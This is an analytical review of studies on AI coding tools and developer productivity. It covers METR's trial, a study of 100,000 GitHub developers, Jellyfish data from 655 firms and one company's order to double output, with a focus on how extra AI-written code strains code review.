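The sample leans towards satisfied users because the researchers excluded anyone who had given up AI tools. Nearly half of the April respondents lived in New Zealand. In both rounds, 84% said AI had made them more productive. The second round took place while METR was timing its first participants, many of whom would have said the same. But over the six months, the share of engineers who said AI had worsened their mental effort, concentration or speed of feedback rose from 14% to 27%.

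### Checking your own AI's code and reviewing a colleague's

In all of these studies, developers who used AI spent less of their time typing code, but the evidence that reviewing takes its place is much weaker. In METR's recordings, checking AI output took 9% of the time, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task, which is too little to describe developers as reviewers.

Checking your own AI's output is also private, unlike code review. The developer chose the task, wrote the prompt and often watched the code appear, so she already knows what it is for. She can discard it without explaining why, but her pull request still needs a colleague's review. Vella and Blincoe similarly treat evaluating AI output as part of writing code, with code review coming afterward.

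METR's trial did not include reviewing other people's pull requests, so it did not measure the usual work of at least one maintainer. Denicola's main work on jsdom in recent years had been responding to pull requests from outside contributors, and the trial was a chance to put them aside and write code.

The trial also did not count the time colleagues spent reviewing the participants' pull requests. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, which would have given those colleagues more to read. The developers also spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review, compared with 9 minutes without AI. Either difference could be due to chance, and the researchers saw no obvious difference in the quality of the pull requests. But if a tool saved the author ten minutes and added fifteen to the reviewer's work, it would slow the team down, and METR's method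 would still measure a speedup.

Shares of time can mislead in the same way. Suppose a developer who used to spend an hour writing a change now spends 25 minutes writing, 20 prompting and waiting, and 25 checking. Writing has fallen from all of her time to about a third, so her job seems to have changed, but the work also takes ten minutes longer, which she might have spent reviewing a colleague's code. If prompting and checking together took only 20 minutes, she would have saved 15 minutes. None of these studies tracked what developers did with any time they saved.

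Working with several agents at once could make reading AI-generated code more like reviewing a colleague's, because the developer reads finished changes that she did not watch being written. Looking back on the trial, Denicola would now write detailed descriptions of all nine tasks that allowed AI, start an agent on each, and review one agent's code while the others worked. Participants in METR's first trial worked with AI on one task at a time. In the second, working in parallel made their time hard to record.

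## From written code to released software: 100,000 GitHub developers

Even if AI tools help developers finish tasks sooner, their teams may not release more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted an AI coding tool, and measured their output at six stages, from lines of code to released versions. Output rose at every stage, but much more at the beginning than at the end. With interactive agents, the average developer changed 741% more lines of code and opened 65% more pull requests, but releases rose by only 20%. They conclude that the work people still do themselves, including review, now limits how much software reaches users.

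### How the researchers found and matched adopters

No public list shows who uses which AI tool, so the researchers used other evidence. Microsoft gave them confidential records of who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when it offered only autocomplete, and who first used its interactive agent in 2025. Claude Code reads a configuration file called CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, so they used the date of a developer's first change to such a file as the date she adopted the tool. Autonomous agents are easier to identify because Copilot's coding agent opens pull requests from its own account and OpenAI's Codex adds a recognisable label to its own.

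The researchers then paired each adopter with a developer who had never adopted any of the tools, using that developer's activity from one year earlier. For example, someone who first used Codex on 10 September 2025 would be paired with someone who had opened a pull request on 10 September 2024. Among the candidates, the researchers chose the one whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's. Requiring activity around the same date helps avoid comparing a developer in a busy spell with one in a quiet spell.

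The study compares adopters with similar developers from a year earlier because many developers with no visible trace of AI in 2025 were probably using it privately, which would have shrunk the estimates. People who had still not adopted any tool by 2025 may also have been less active in general, which would have inflated the estimates. The drawback is that other things changed during the year between each pair. If chatbots or other AI tools made the adopters faster in the meantime, the method would count that gain as an effect of the tool under study.

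The researchers calculated each developer's output as a percentage of her own average over the 11 weeks before adoption, and then averaged the percentages. This gives an occasional contributor as much weight as a full-time professional. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The study's headline figures are therefore averages across adopters, and the total amount of code probably grew by much less.

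### Gains at each stage

The table gives the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The researchers prefer these weeks because output jumps when people first try a tool and then settles down. The last column adds together the effects of the three kinds of tool, as the paper's headline figures do.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
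| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

Commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents as well, and 180% with all three types of tool. With all three, the number of projects rose by about 50% and the number of releases by about 30%.

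Nobody in the study experienced the 180% gain, which combines results from different groups of developers. The autocomplete figure comes from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 and averaged 18 commits a week beforehand, while the agent figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025 and averaged about six. Adding the gains assumes that each tool would help the other group by the same percentage.

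The 30% increase in releases also leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves, so comparing it with the 180% increase in commits, which includes them, is misleading. Autocomplete and interactive agents together raised commits by 145% and releases by 30%, which is still a large difference.

Press reports have blurred the same distinction. Quartz (2026) credited the 741% rise in code and the 20% rise in releases to "the latest AI coding tools", which readers could easily take to mean autonomous agents. Both figures are the paper's estimates for interactive agents. Eastwood's summary from the MIT Sloan School of Management, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, correctly explains that the researchers did not calculate a release effect for autonomous agents.

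However, the 20% estimate for releases also includes people who had adopted an autonomous agent. For commits, Demirer and colleagues separated the two kinds of agent by counting commits inside an agent's pull requests as the autonomous agent's work and treating any rise in the same developer's other commits as the effect of interactive agents. They could not divide releases in this way. The estimate also varies widely by tool. Releases rose by 38% among adopters of Copilot's autonomous agent and 29% among adopters of Claude Code, but hardly at all among adopters of Codex or Copilot's interactive agent.

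The busiest developers gained least. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of adopters, who had averaged less than one commit every two weeks, and by 62% among the most active quarter. The researchers also calculated percentage changes from the change in the number of commits, pull requests and so on within each tenth of developers. Commits rose by 12% in the tenth that had made the most commits beforehand, and pull requests rose by 9% in the tenth that had opened the most. Lines of code fell by 3% in the tenth that had changed the most lines, and releases did not detectably change in the tenth that had released most often. The researchers limited the influence of extreme values, which may hide some of the gains among the most active developers. Still, these figures suggest that an employer of busy full-time developers should expect much smaller gains than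 the averages in the table.

The gains also depended on the AI model behind the tool. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the increase in commits shrank and levelled off, then grew sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in late November 2025. The researchers attribute the sharp growth to the better model, because practice with the tool would have produced a steadier rise.

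### Checking the method with tools that contain no AI

Matching can't fully rule out that people adopt a tool because they are about to do more work. To see how large this problem was, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI, GitHub Pro and Docker. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra collaboration features. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run the same way on any computer. Docker users leave a configuration file in their projects, much as Claude Code users do.

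Developers who adopted GitHub Pro or Docker became much more active at first, but most of the increase faded within about five weeks. By weeks 21 to 30, commits were 14% higher for GitHub Pro, which could easily be chance, and 23% higher for Docker. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so the researchers treat its 23% as an upper limit on the method's bias. Subtracting it from the 109% for interactive agents still leaves a gain of about 86%.

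The check is less reassuring for autocomplete. The tools without AI had much smaller effects than agents at every stage, but Demirer and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that this also holds for autocomplete. Lines of code rose by 183% after people adopted Docker, compared with 228% for autocomplete. Files rose by 68% with Docker and 51% with autocomplete, pull requests by 22% and 11%, and releases by 12% and 10%. So people who adopt a tool that writes no code also show large gains in code that shrink on the way to a release. Some of the pattern may reflect a rise in GitHub activity when somebody starts a new piece of work.

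The size of autocomplete's effect on commits is better supported. Earlier field experiments, which also involved Demirer and Musolff, found that autocomplete raised productivity by about 26%, not far from the 36% here.

### A model in which people limit the machines

To explain why the gains shrink, the researchers model software production as a chain of the six stages in the table. Each stage's output depends on both the output of the stage before and the effort people must put in, such as checking that the pieces work together or deciding what belongs in a release.

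The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. If it is well above 1, a big increase in code can mostly replace human effort. If it is zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

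Suppose that AI multiplies the output of one step by A and that people put the same effort into the next step as before. The output of the next step then grows by the factor

G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the incoming material, 1 − θ is the weight of human effort, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3. With equal weights (θ = 0.5), doubling the machine's output gives

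G = (0.5 × 2⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

so the final product grows by about 21%. If the machine's output grows without limit, A⁻³ shrinks to zero and

G = 0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

which is a rise of only 26%. Doubling the machine's output therefore achieves most of what unlimited output could. The result depends heavily on the elasticity. With equal weights, unlimited machine output would double the final product at an elasticity of 0.5 and multiply it by eight at 0.75. At 1 or above there would be no ceiling.

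The weights that best fit the data are 0.75 for the incoming material and 0.25 for human effort, though equal weights make the arithmetic easier. The researchers fitted the model to autocomplete alone because it helps only with the first step, writing lines. Applying the formula five times, starting from the 228% rise in lines, gives gains of 54% for files (51% measured), 30% for commits (36%), 19% for pull requests (11%), 13% for projects (14%) and 9% for releases (10%).

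In the fitted model, even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only about 9%, because people's effort at the five later steps stays the same. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so under the model they must also help with later steps. The researchers reach the same conclusion from the files, commits and pull requests, which rose much more than the model would allow if the agents only wrote lines. Tools that start closer to the end of the chain also raise releases more. If agents could open unlimited pull requests, the model would allow a 32% rise in releases.

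These ceilings assume that people's effort at each step stays fixed. A developer who saves five hours of writing might spend some of them reviewing colleagues' code or preparing a release, and output would then rise further. Demirer and colleagues describe the model as highly stylised and its estimates as suggestive. The elasticity is also based entirely on autocomplete, the tool whose effects look much like Docker's.

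A post on the computing blog muratbuffalo (2026), also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, objects to treating software as a production line, since a single commit often changes fifty files. But it still treats the idea as useful and restates it with Amdahl's law, a computing rule that speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part takes. By comparing the gains in commits with the gains in releases, the post calculates that AI can speed up about 35% of the work of producing software. Even infinitely fast commits would then raise releases by at most about 53%.

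That ceiling is higher than the study's. Amdahl's law is the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5, while the ceiling in the researchers' fitted model is only about 20%, even with unlimited commits. The post also cites the similar results for all three kinds of tool as a sign that the 35% is stable, but its calculation for autonomous agents uses the 30% rise in releases, which excludes those agents.

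### Reviewing is one of several slow stages

Demirer and colleagues expect the slowest human stage to determine how much software is released, but they don't claim that this stage is always code review. Their conclusion lists reviewing, integrating and distributing code, and elsewhere they mention testing, polishing and adapting a product until people want it. Demirer told Eastwood that companies could move people to merging, releasing, maintaining and updating software, and could use AI to reduce the bureaucracy around approvals. According to muratbuffalo, most of the work that AI cannot speed up is finding and defining tasks, planning and meetings.

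The study's numbers also show that a colleague's review can't explain most of the drop. With interactive agents, the gain falls from 741% for lines to 109% for commits before anybody opens a pull request. The researchers count pull requests when developers open them, so code review can affect only the later fall, from 65% for pull requests to 20% for releases, as can anything else that happens between the two. In the earlier steps, the developer may be checking the agent's work herself, and the agents may also write more lines than the task needs. Demirer and colleagues accept that wordy code could inflate the counts of lines and files, but argue that it wouldn't affect commits, pull requests or releases.

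Part of the later fall may come from how the researchers measured output. They counted how many different projects a developer worked on each week, so a developer who triples her output on a single project shows no gain. For releases, they looked at the projects a developer had worked on in the past 12 weeks and counted how many released at least one new version that week. A project that goes from one release a week to three also shows no gain. A colleague's release counts even if the developer had nothing to do with it.

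The release figures also cover far fewer people, because the researchers could calculate a percentage change only for developers with at least one release in the 11 weeks before adoption. That left 2,800 of the 17,346 matched Claude Code adopters and excluded anyone whom AI helped to release a project for the first time. Many teams that run websites also publish each change without creating a release on GitHub. The true gain in finished software could therefore be larger than 20%.

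The study offers only indirect support for the prediction that developers will become reviewers. The researchers did not count or time reviews, or ask developers how they spent their days. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) nonetheless cites the 741% and 20% figures and concludes that evaluating code has replaced writing it as the developer's main skill. That could be true, but the figures would be the same if developers spent the extra time planning releases or in meetings, or if nobody dealt with the extra code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured review delays directly in company data.

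### More new apps, but no more use

Many projects released on GitHub have hardly any users, so the researchers also looked at four places where people get software: Apple's App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

Apple's store had the clearest rise, from between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026, though the growth began before agents became common. New apps on Google Play had been falling for years, to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge showed no acceleration.

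More new apps did not lead to more use. For three of the stores, the researchers added up the use of each month's new apps over their first three months. They measured use by downloads for Android apps and Chrome extensions, and by the number of ratings for Apple apps, because Apple doesn't publish downloads. The totals stayed roughly level for Apple and Android and fell for Chrome, where they had already been falling before agents arrived. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

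Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations that their data can't distinguish between. The additional apps may be worse, perhaps because AI lets people publish things that were not worth building before. Or the apps may be as good as ever but compete for the same number of users, who can find and try only a limited number of them. In the second case, faster reviewing would not help, because the limit does not come from how developers work.

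The timing fits the spread of coding agents, but this part of the study has no control group. Some new apps may exist because customers wanted AI features, whatever tools their developers used. Three months is also a short time for an app to find users, and a small app can be valuable to the few people who use it.

### What public code leaves out

The developer figures cover only public projects. Using GitHub's internal records for November 2025, the researchers found that their method identified 24% of the people who used Copilot's autonomous agent. The rest used it only in private projects. The people identified did 73% of their work with the agent in public projects. The researchers take this as a sign that the study captures these developers' work well, but it provides little information about the other 76%, many of whom presumably work for companies that keep their code private.

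Their evidence on quality is also thin. They infer it from ratings and downloads and did not test the code or count its faults, so a release with new bugs counts the same as one that fixes old ones. The app stores also leave out most software that companies write for their own staff or sell to other businesses. Such software often needs security checks, approvals and customer testing before anybody can use it, so the gap between writing and releasing code could be wider there than on GitHub.

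## How 655 firms moved work from coding to reviewing

Most company code is private, so GitHub's public data shows little about how AI has changed the work of companies' developers. Chen and Stratton, two economists at Harvard, studied that work using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking what engineering teams do. They estimate that after a firm adopts AI agents, its engineers' coding labour falls by 22.7% and their reviewing labour rises by 43.4%. Measuring labour tests the claim that developers will become reviewers more directly than counting code or releases does.

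### Following the work through company records

Jellyfish collects five kinds of record from each client: staff lists, code activity on GitHub and similar sites, task lists, calendars, and use of three AI tools (Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code). Many of the tasks come from Jira, a program teams use to list their work. A Jira "issue" is one task, such as fixing a postcode checker, and an "epic" is a whole project or feature. Teams resolve an issue once its code is running in the live product, so resolved issues are closer to finished software than pull requests are.

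To isolate the effect of AI, Chen and Stratton compare how firms changed after adopting it with how similar firms changed over the same period if they had not yet adopted it or never did. If one firm starts using agents in March and a similar firm starts in September, the second is a control for the first until September. Chen and Stratton think the timing has little to do with how a firm was growing, because some firms take much longer than others to gather information, get security and legal approval and run small trials before they buy. This assumption would not hold for a firm that bought agents as part of a wider drive to speed up engineering.

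They also assign adoption dates by firm, so their averages include engineers who never use the new tool. This helps explain why their effects are smaller than the 65% rise in pull requests that Demirer and colleagues found among individual adopters of interactive agents.

The results have changed as the data have grown. Jellyfish said a preliminary version, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, showed faster coding but no significant increase in features shipped. The newsletter article *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the 14 November version, which covers 720,542 engineers. *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode of the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same numbers of engineers and firms. The table compares the effects of adopting agents in the August and November versions.

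| | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Period | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |

In August, Chen and Stratton thought they could rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. By November, their best estimate for resolved issues was above that limit. The five additional months of data or the different set of firms may explain the change. Either way, there is now weaker evidence that the extra code never becomes finished work, although pull requests still rose about 2.6 times as much as resolved issues.

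If issues became larger on average, that could hide some of the growth in output. Chen and Stratton checked for this in the August version by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. They also estimated the effects of the older autocomplete and chat tools, which were much smaller. The estimated increases were 12% in lines of code and 5% in pull requests, and neither was statistically significant.

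### Slower approval

After firms adopted agents, the time from opening a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%, equivalent to going from two days to just over three. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review then took 58.5% longer. The overall rise should fall between those two figures if all three were averages over the same pull requests, so Chen and Stratton probably used slightly different sets. Reviewers also left 38.6% more comments on each change, and in the August version a larger share of changes needed revision.

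Demirer and colleagues estimated that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort and inferred that human effort limits output, but they couldn't tell which human task was the slow one. Chen and Stratton observed the delay in code review. In their model of software production, AI can both increase the amount of code that reaches reviewers and lower its quality, and either change can lengthen the review queue.

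### How much labour moved

Jellyfish's five kinds of record do not include timesheets. GitHub's data show when a colleague commented on a pull request, but not how long she spent reading it. The amount of reviewing labour therefore has to be inferred from dated events, and Woodruff gives Chen and Stratton's two estimates without explaining the method behind them.

Their other results help to show what the estimates can mean. A crude method would treat the whole length of a review as work. With 35.7% more pull requests, each under review for 58.5% longer, reviewing labour would then be

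1.357 × 1.585 ≈ 2.15

times what it was, a rise of 115%. The actual estimate is 43.4%, so it probably leaves out most of the hours in which a half-reviewed pull request waits for somebody to reply.

Reviewing labour per pull request rose by only about 6% (1.434 ÷ 1.357 ≈ 1.06), and the average pull request also grew by about 6% (1.44 ÷ 1.357 ≈ 1.06). If all these percentages describe the same engineers, reviewing grew almost exactly in proportion to the amount of code. Woodruff concludes that the typical firm responded to AI by "reading harder", but firms seem to have read more code with about the same effort per line.

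The estimates are easier to interpret as hours in a week. Earlier studies cited in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) put reviewing at 3.2 hours a week at Google and 6.4 hours among open-source developers, who reported their own time. Take an engineer between the two, who codes for 20 hours a week and reviews for 5. Applying the estimates gives

coding: 20 × (1 − 0.227) ≈ 15.5 hours

reviewing: 5 × (1 + 0.434) ≈ 7.2 hours

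Reviewing rises from 20% to 32% of the time she spends coding and reviewing. That is a large change in her week, but she still codes for more than twice as long as she reviews.

If the average percentage changes apply, an engineer who coded for 12 hours and reviewed for 8 before adoption would go to about 9.3 and 11.5, so reviewing would take up 55% of the combined time. Under the same assumption, engineers who spent more than about 35% of their coding and reviewing time on reviews before adoption would now spend more time reviewing than coding. Many senior engineers may be in this group, but the typical engineer probably isn't.

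In the first example, the total time spent coding and reviewing also falls from 25 hours to 22.6. The other 2.4 hours could have gone into planning, meetings or, if it doesn't count as coding, writing instructions for agents. If those hours did not go into work on the same issues, engineers would be resolving 13.7% more issues in less time, or roughly a quarter more per hour of coding and reviewing.

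Engineers also read their own agents' output before they open a pull request, so an estimate from company records would probably include that time under coding, if it included it at all. Some of the remaining 15.5 hours may therefore be reading too, and the shift from writing to reading could be larger than the shift from coding to code review.

Most of the change seems to have happened within existing jobs. In the August version, Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment. They could rule out falls of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, counted from LinkedIn, and more than 13.8% in active engineers on Jellyfish. The second limit still allows for a sizeable cut in engineers, but neither result suggests that firms replaced coders with a new group of reviewers.

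### An earlier study that found almost no change

Chen and Stratton seem to contradict this in an earlier post on Jellyfish's website, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?* They studied the descriptions of about 17 million Jira issues from 500 firms and concluded that AI was increasing demand for coding instead of moving engineers to other work.

The researchers had a language model sort a 1% sample of the issues into 12 categories, such as user interface changes, code refactoring, security and code review, and then trained a smaller neural network to label the rest. Based on interviews with engineers and managers, they classed a category as exposed to AI if it relied on coding and needed little knowledge of the particular company. Before firms adopted AI, 54% of the average worker's monthly tasks were in exposed categories. Adoption raised that share by one percentage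 point.

The post covers Copilot and Cursor, which Chen and Stratton treated as interactive tools. They warned that agents working more independently might have very different effects. The tools of that period seem to have only slightly changed how developers divided their time. *Impact of AI-Tooling on the Engineering Workspace* (Chretien and Albarran, 2024), written by two Jellyfish employees using the same platform, found that the share of time Copilot users spent coding fell by 3% on average and by 15% at most.

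Chen and Stratton's two studies also measured different things, with the first counting engineers' tasks and the second estimating the labour that went into coding and reviewing. Teams rarely create a Jira issue for each review, since the review is a step in finishing some other task. After a firm adopts agents, an engineer and her colleagues might spend fewer hours writing code and more hours reviewing it. A list of her tasks would not show this change if she had ten tasks a month, five or six of them exposed to AI, both before and after adoption.

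Tasks exposed to AI required technical skill more often than other tasks did, and decision-making or collaboration less often. Chen and Stratton suggest that engineers who do more of these tasks could have fewer chances to show the judgement that helps them get promoted. They also see a lasting need for engineers who can help with coding, not just a shift towards senior staff and managers.

### Only some colleagues know the code

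Woodruff argues that neither hiring more reviewers nor asking everyone to review would quickly fix a firm's shortage of reviewers, because useful reviewing depends on knowing the code. In Chen and Stratton's data, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews.

In a hypothetical team of ten engineers, two understand the payment system. They used to write most of the changes to it and review each other's work. With agents, the other eight can also produce payment code, and payment pull requests rise from four to 12 a week. The two experts now have to review all 12, and their colleagues can do little to help, even with time to spare. An eleventh engineer would not help until she had learned how the payment system works. Xu and colleagues described a similar effect of Copilot in open-source projects, arguing that code from occasional contributors added to the work of the people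 who knew the project best.

Newman and colleagues heard related complaints at the company they studied. Interviewees were frustrated by how the company assigned pull requests to reviewers, and one said that a reviewer doesn't really know whether the code does what its author intended. The survey results were inconclusive on whether not knowing the author's intent makes people worse at reviewing.

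The 82.8% figure shows whom teams choose as reviewers, but not how many more mistakes other people would miss, so it doesn't establish Woodruff's argument on its own. Woodruff also reports that the share would be 17.2% if firms picked reviewers at random. The two percentages add up to exactly 100, which suggests a misreading, and 17.2% may be the share of reviews by people who did not know the code. If so, there is no benchmark for the 82.8%. A benchmark matters because any reviewer would know the code on a small team where everyone has worked on everything.

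If the argument is right, agents could also shrink the supply of reviewers over time. The developers GitHub interviewed in 2024 said they learned by implementing things themselves, and engineers who write less code may come to know less of it. Reviewing also spreads knowledge of the code, so reviewing more could make up some of the loss.

The extra code did not seem to bring more faults. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly and, if anything, fell slightly. Since pull requests rose by 35.7%, there were about a quarter fewer bug reports per pull request. Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams respond to a surge in code by approving it without proper review, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. In this account, reviewers are catching poor code and sending it back, which is partly why approval takes longer.

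Bug reports are a limited measure of quality, though, and Woodruff notes that the paper has no data on outages. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all such code. This kind of rule adds work for senior engineers, who are already in the shortest supply.

In a 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers, another analytics vendor, Faros AI, found that teams using AI heavily had 98% more merged pull requests, 91% longer reviews and 9% more bugs, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). But those teams may differ from others in many other ways. Chen and Stratton compare each firm with its own past as well as with other firms, so their result on bugs deserves more weight. Both studies found that review slowed considerably.

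### Two forecasts for 2031

Chen and Stratton also use their model to simulate the next five years. If reviewing continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 (roughly 10% a year) and then levels off. If reviewing speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4% (roughly 35% a year).

The pace of review is the only assumption Woodruff reports. In the first scenario, growth stops because reviewers can approve only a limited amount of code, and the rest waits. Both scenarios also seem to assume that AI will keep making coding faster. They also require customers for the software that passes review, but Demirer and colleagues found that a moderate increase in the number of new apps brought no increase in total use. The 341.4% is therefore better read as a measure of how much the model's results depend on review than as a prediction.

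People would need to read several times faster to reach the second figure, which is hard to imagine unless machines do much of the reviewing. By November, 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI tools for code review, but people still did most of the reviews and wrote most of the comments. If AI took over most of that work, developers might not remain reviewers for long. Yamashita (2026), writing for the Japanese news site ITmedia, reports that the paper's estimates for 2031 include a fall of up to 76% in engineers' employment, depending on how good AI becomes at reviewing code.

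Woodruff worries that firms will pursue the larger number by making review look faster. A company could approve more changes automatically, let one AI model sign off on another's work or set targets for approval time. These steps would shorten the delays that managers see on their screens. Smaller changes and better tests would shorten them too, while helping people understand the code. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees already described pressure to approve quickly: "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review."

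### Firms that pay for measurement

Jellyfish's clients are unusual employers because they pay for software that monitors their engineers' work. The firms in Chen and Stratton's earlier study had also agreed to take part in research. Woodruff presumes such companies are more disciplined than most.

Managers at these firms can see a growing queue of pull requests and may move engineers to deal with it. At other firms, the queue might grow unnoticed or reviewers might approve changes without checking them properly. The estimated rise in reviewing labour may therefore be larger than the average across all firms, and bug reports may not hold steady elsewhere. Comparing early adopters with late ones doesn't solve this problem, because all of them are Jellyfish clients.

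The clients also use AI heavily. Jellyfish reports that over half of the more than 700 companies in its benchmark use AI coding tools consistently, and 64% generate most of their code with AI's help. The quarter of companies that use AI most have twice the throughput of low adopters. That difference is much larger than the 35.7% rise in pull requests that Chen and Stratton attribute to agents, perhaps because companies that were already faster also adopted more AI.

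The firms are also fairly large. The benchmark covers about 200,000 engineers, or nearly 300 per company. (Chen and Stratton's 720,542 probably includes people who left between 2021 and 2026.) A start-up whose five developers all know the whole program would be less likely to run short of qualified reviewers, and the same agents might move less work into review there. An average across 655 firms also can't show how any one of them reorganised its reviewing. That is easier to trace in a single company, such as the one in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) that ordered its developers to double their output.

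## One company's order to double output, and what happened to its reviewers

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers and asked them to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company would measure progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The engineers met the target by April 2026. Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests, and the company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

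Hao He, Shyam Agarwal and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities, studied what followed in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, which they published in July 2026 and revised in December. The company, which they don't name, gave them its internal records but took no part in the analysis. It sells software to other businesses and has several hundred people in research and development. The researchers chose it because it was young, keen on AI and willing to pay for commercial AI tools without a cap, and they expect the same order to achieve less at most other companies. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

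The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and log who used Cursor or Claude Code each month. The company labels pull requests it attributes to AI. Hardly any had the label before the order, and about 90% had it by the end.

### How much of the doubling came from AI

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer including idle months, increased by a factor of 2.31. The 246 developers who were active throughout the period produced 2.3 times as much, so new hires don't explain the rise.

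The order reached everybody on the same day, so the researchers could not separate its direct effect from anything else that changed across the company. They estimated the effect of adopting AI instead, because developers did that at different times. Some used Cursor before the order, and most took up Claude Code after it. Of the 564 developers with at least three active months, 113 never adopted either tool, according to the logs, and served as controls. The main model is

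log y = a + m + β·A + λ·log(1 + L) + ε

where y is the number of pull requests a developer opens in a month, a is her usual level, and m is whatever affected the whole company that month. A is 1 if she has adopted an AI tool and 0 if she hasn't, L is the number of AI-written lines she had accumulated by the end of the previous month, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The researchers estimate β at 0.11 and λ at 0.025. At the level of use in April 2026, the two AI terms add up to 0.38, and e^0.38 ≈ 1.46. The main estimate is therefore that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, and most of the remaining rise went into m.

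Even the 1.46 is partly uncertain, because accumulated use contributes about 0.27 of the 0.38, and a developer who opens more pull requests for any reason also accumulates more AI-written lines. The researchers therefore treat that part as an association. The jump at adoption alone is a factor of e^0.11, or about 1.12.

They also estimated one average effect of adoption, ignoring how heavily each person used the tools, with several methods.

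| Method | Output after adoption |
|---|---|
| One adjustment for the months after the order | 1.42× |
| Separate adjustment for every month | 1.22× |
| Comparison only with developers who had not yet adopted | 1.18×, not significant |
| Prediction from months without AI use | 1.14×, borderline |

The two lowest estimates come from methods that never use developers who have already adopted AI as controls for later adopters. These methods avoid a known bias, but few people were left for comparison by early 2026, and their output was rising too. The company may have been speeding up for reasons unrelated to AI, or the controls may have been using AI that the logs missed, since 36 of the 113 had opened at least one pull request with the AI label. When the researchers counted those 36 as adopters, the estimate in the table's top row rose from 1.42 to 1.51.

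In July, the researchers reported that output kept growing after adoption and reached 1.99 times its earlier level after nine months. The December revision accounts for company-wide changes in each month. In its estimates, output rises in the first month after adoption but doesn't climb steadily after that, staying at 1.2 to 1.4 times its earlier level, depending on the method. AI very probably raised output at this company, but only part of the doubling can be attributed to it from the records. Reviewers had to handle the extra pull requests whatever the cause.

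### Checking whether engineers gamed the target

Counting pull requests gives engineers a reason to split their work into smaller ones, but pull requests at this company got larger. The median grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, while the number of files in each stayed about the same. This is evidence against splitting, but it doesn't prove that engineers did more useful work, because AI tools may write wordier code.

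Engineers could also have padded their totals with easy chores, such as updating the outside software a program relies on. The researchers sorted pull requests by their titles and the names of their branches (the working copies in which developers make changes). At the level of AI use in April 2026, the model's estimates are 2.6 times the earlier number for bug fixes, 2.1 times for new features and 1.9 times for maintenance, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. A third of the pull requests had titles too vague to classify. AI tools also write more consistent titles than people do, which could account for some of the growth in the named categories.

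Longer hours explain little of the rise. Developers were active on about 15 days a month, up from 14, while their pull requests per active day rose from 1.4 to 2.5. But the share of activity outside normal hours increased from 7% to 11%.

None of these checks can show whether customers got twice as much. The researchers had no access to the company's task list or release records, so they could not count resolved issues as Chen and Stratton did. They also had no similar company without a target for comparison, which they acknowledge leaves some inflation possible.

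### Twice as many pull requests for each reviewer

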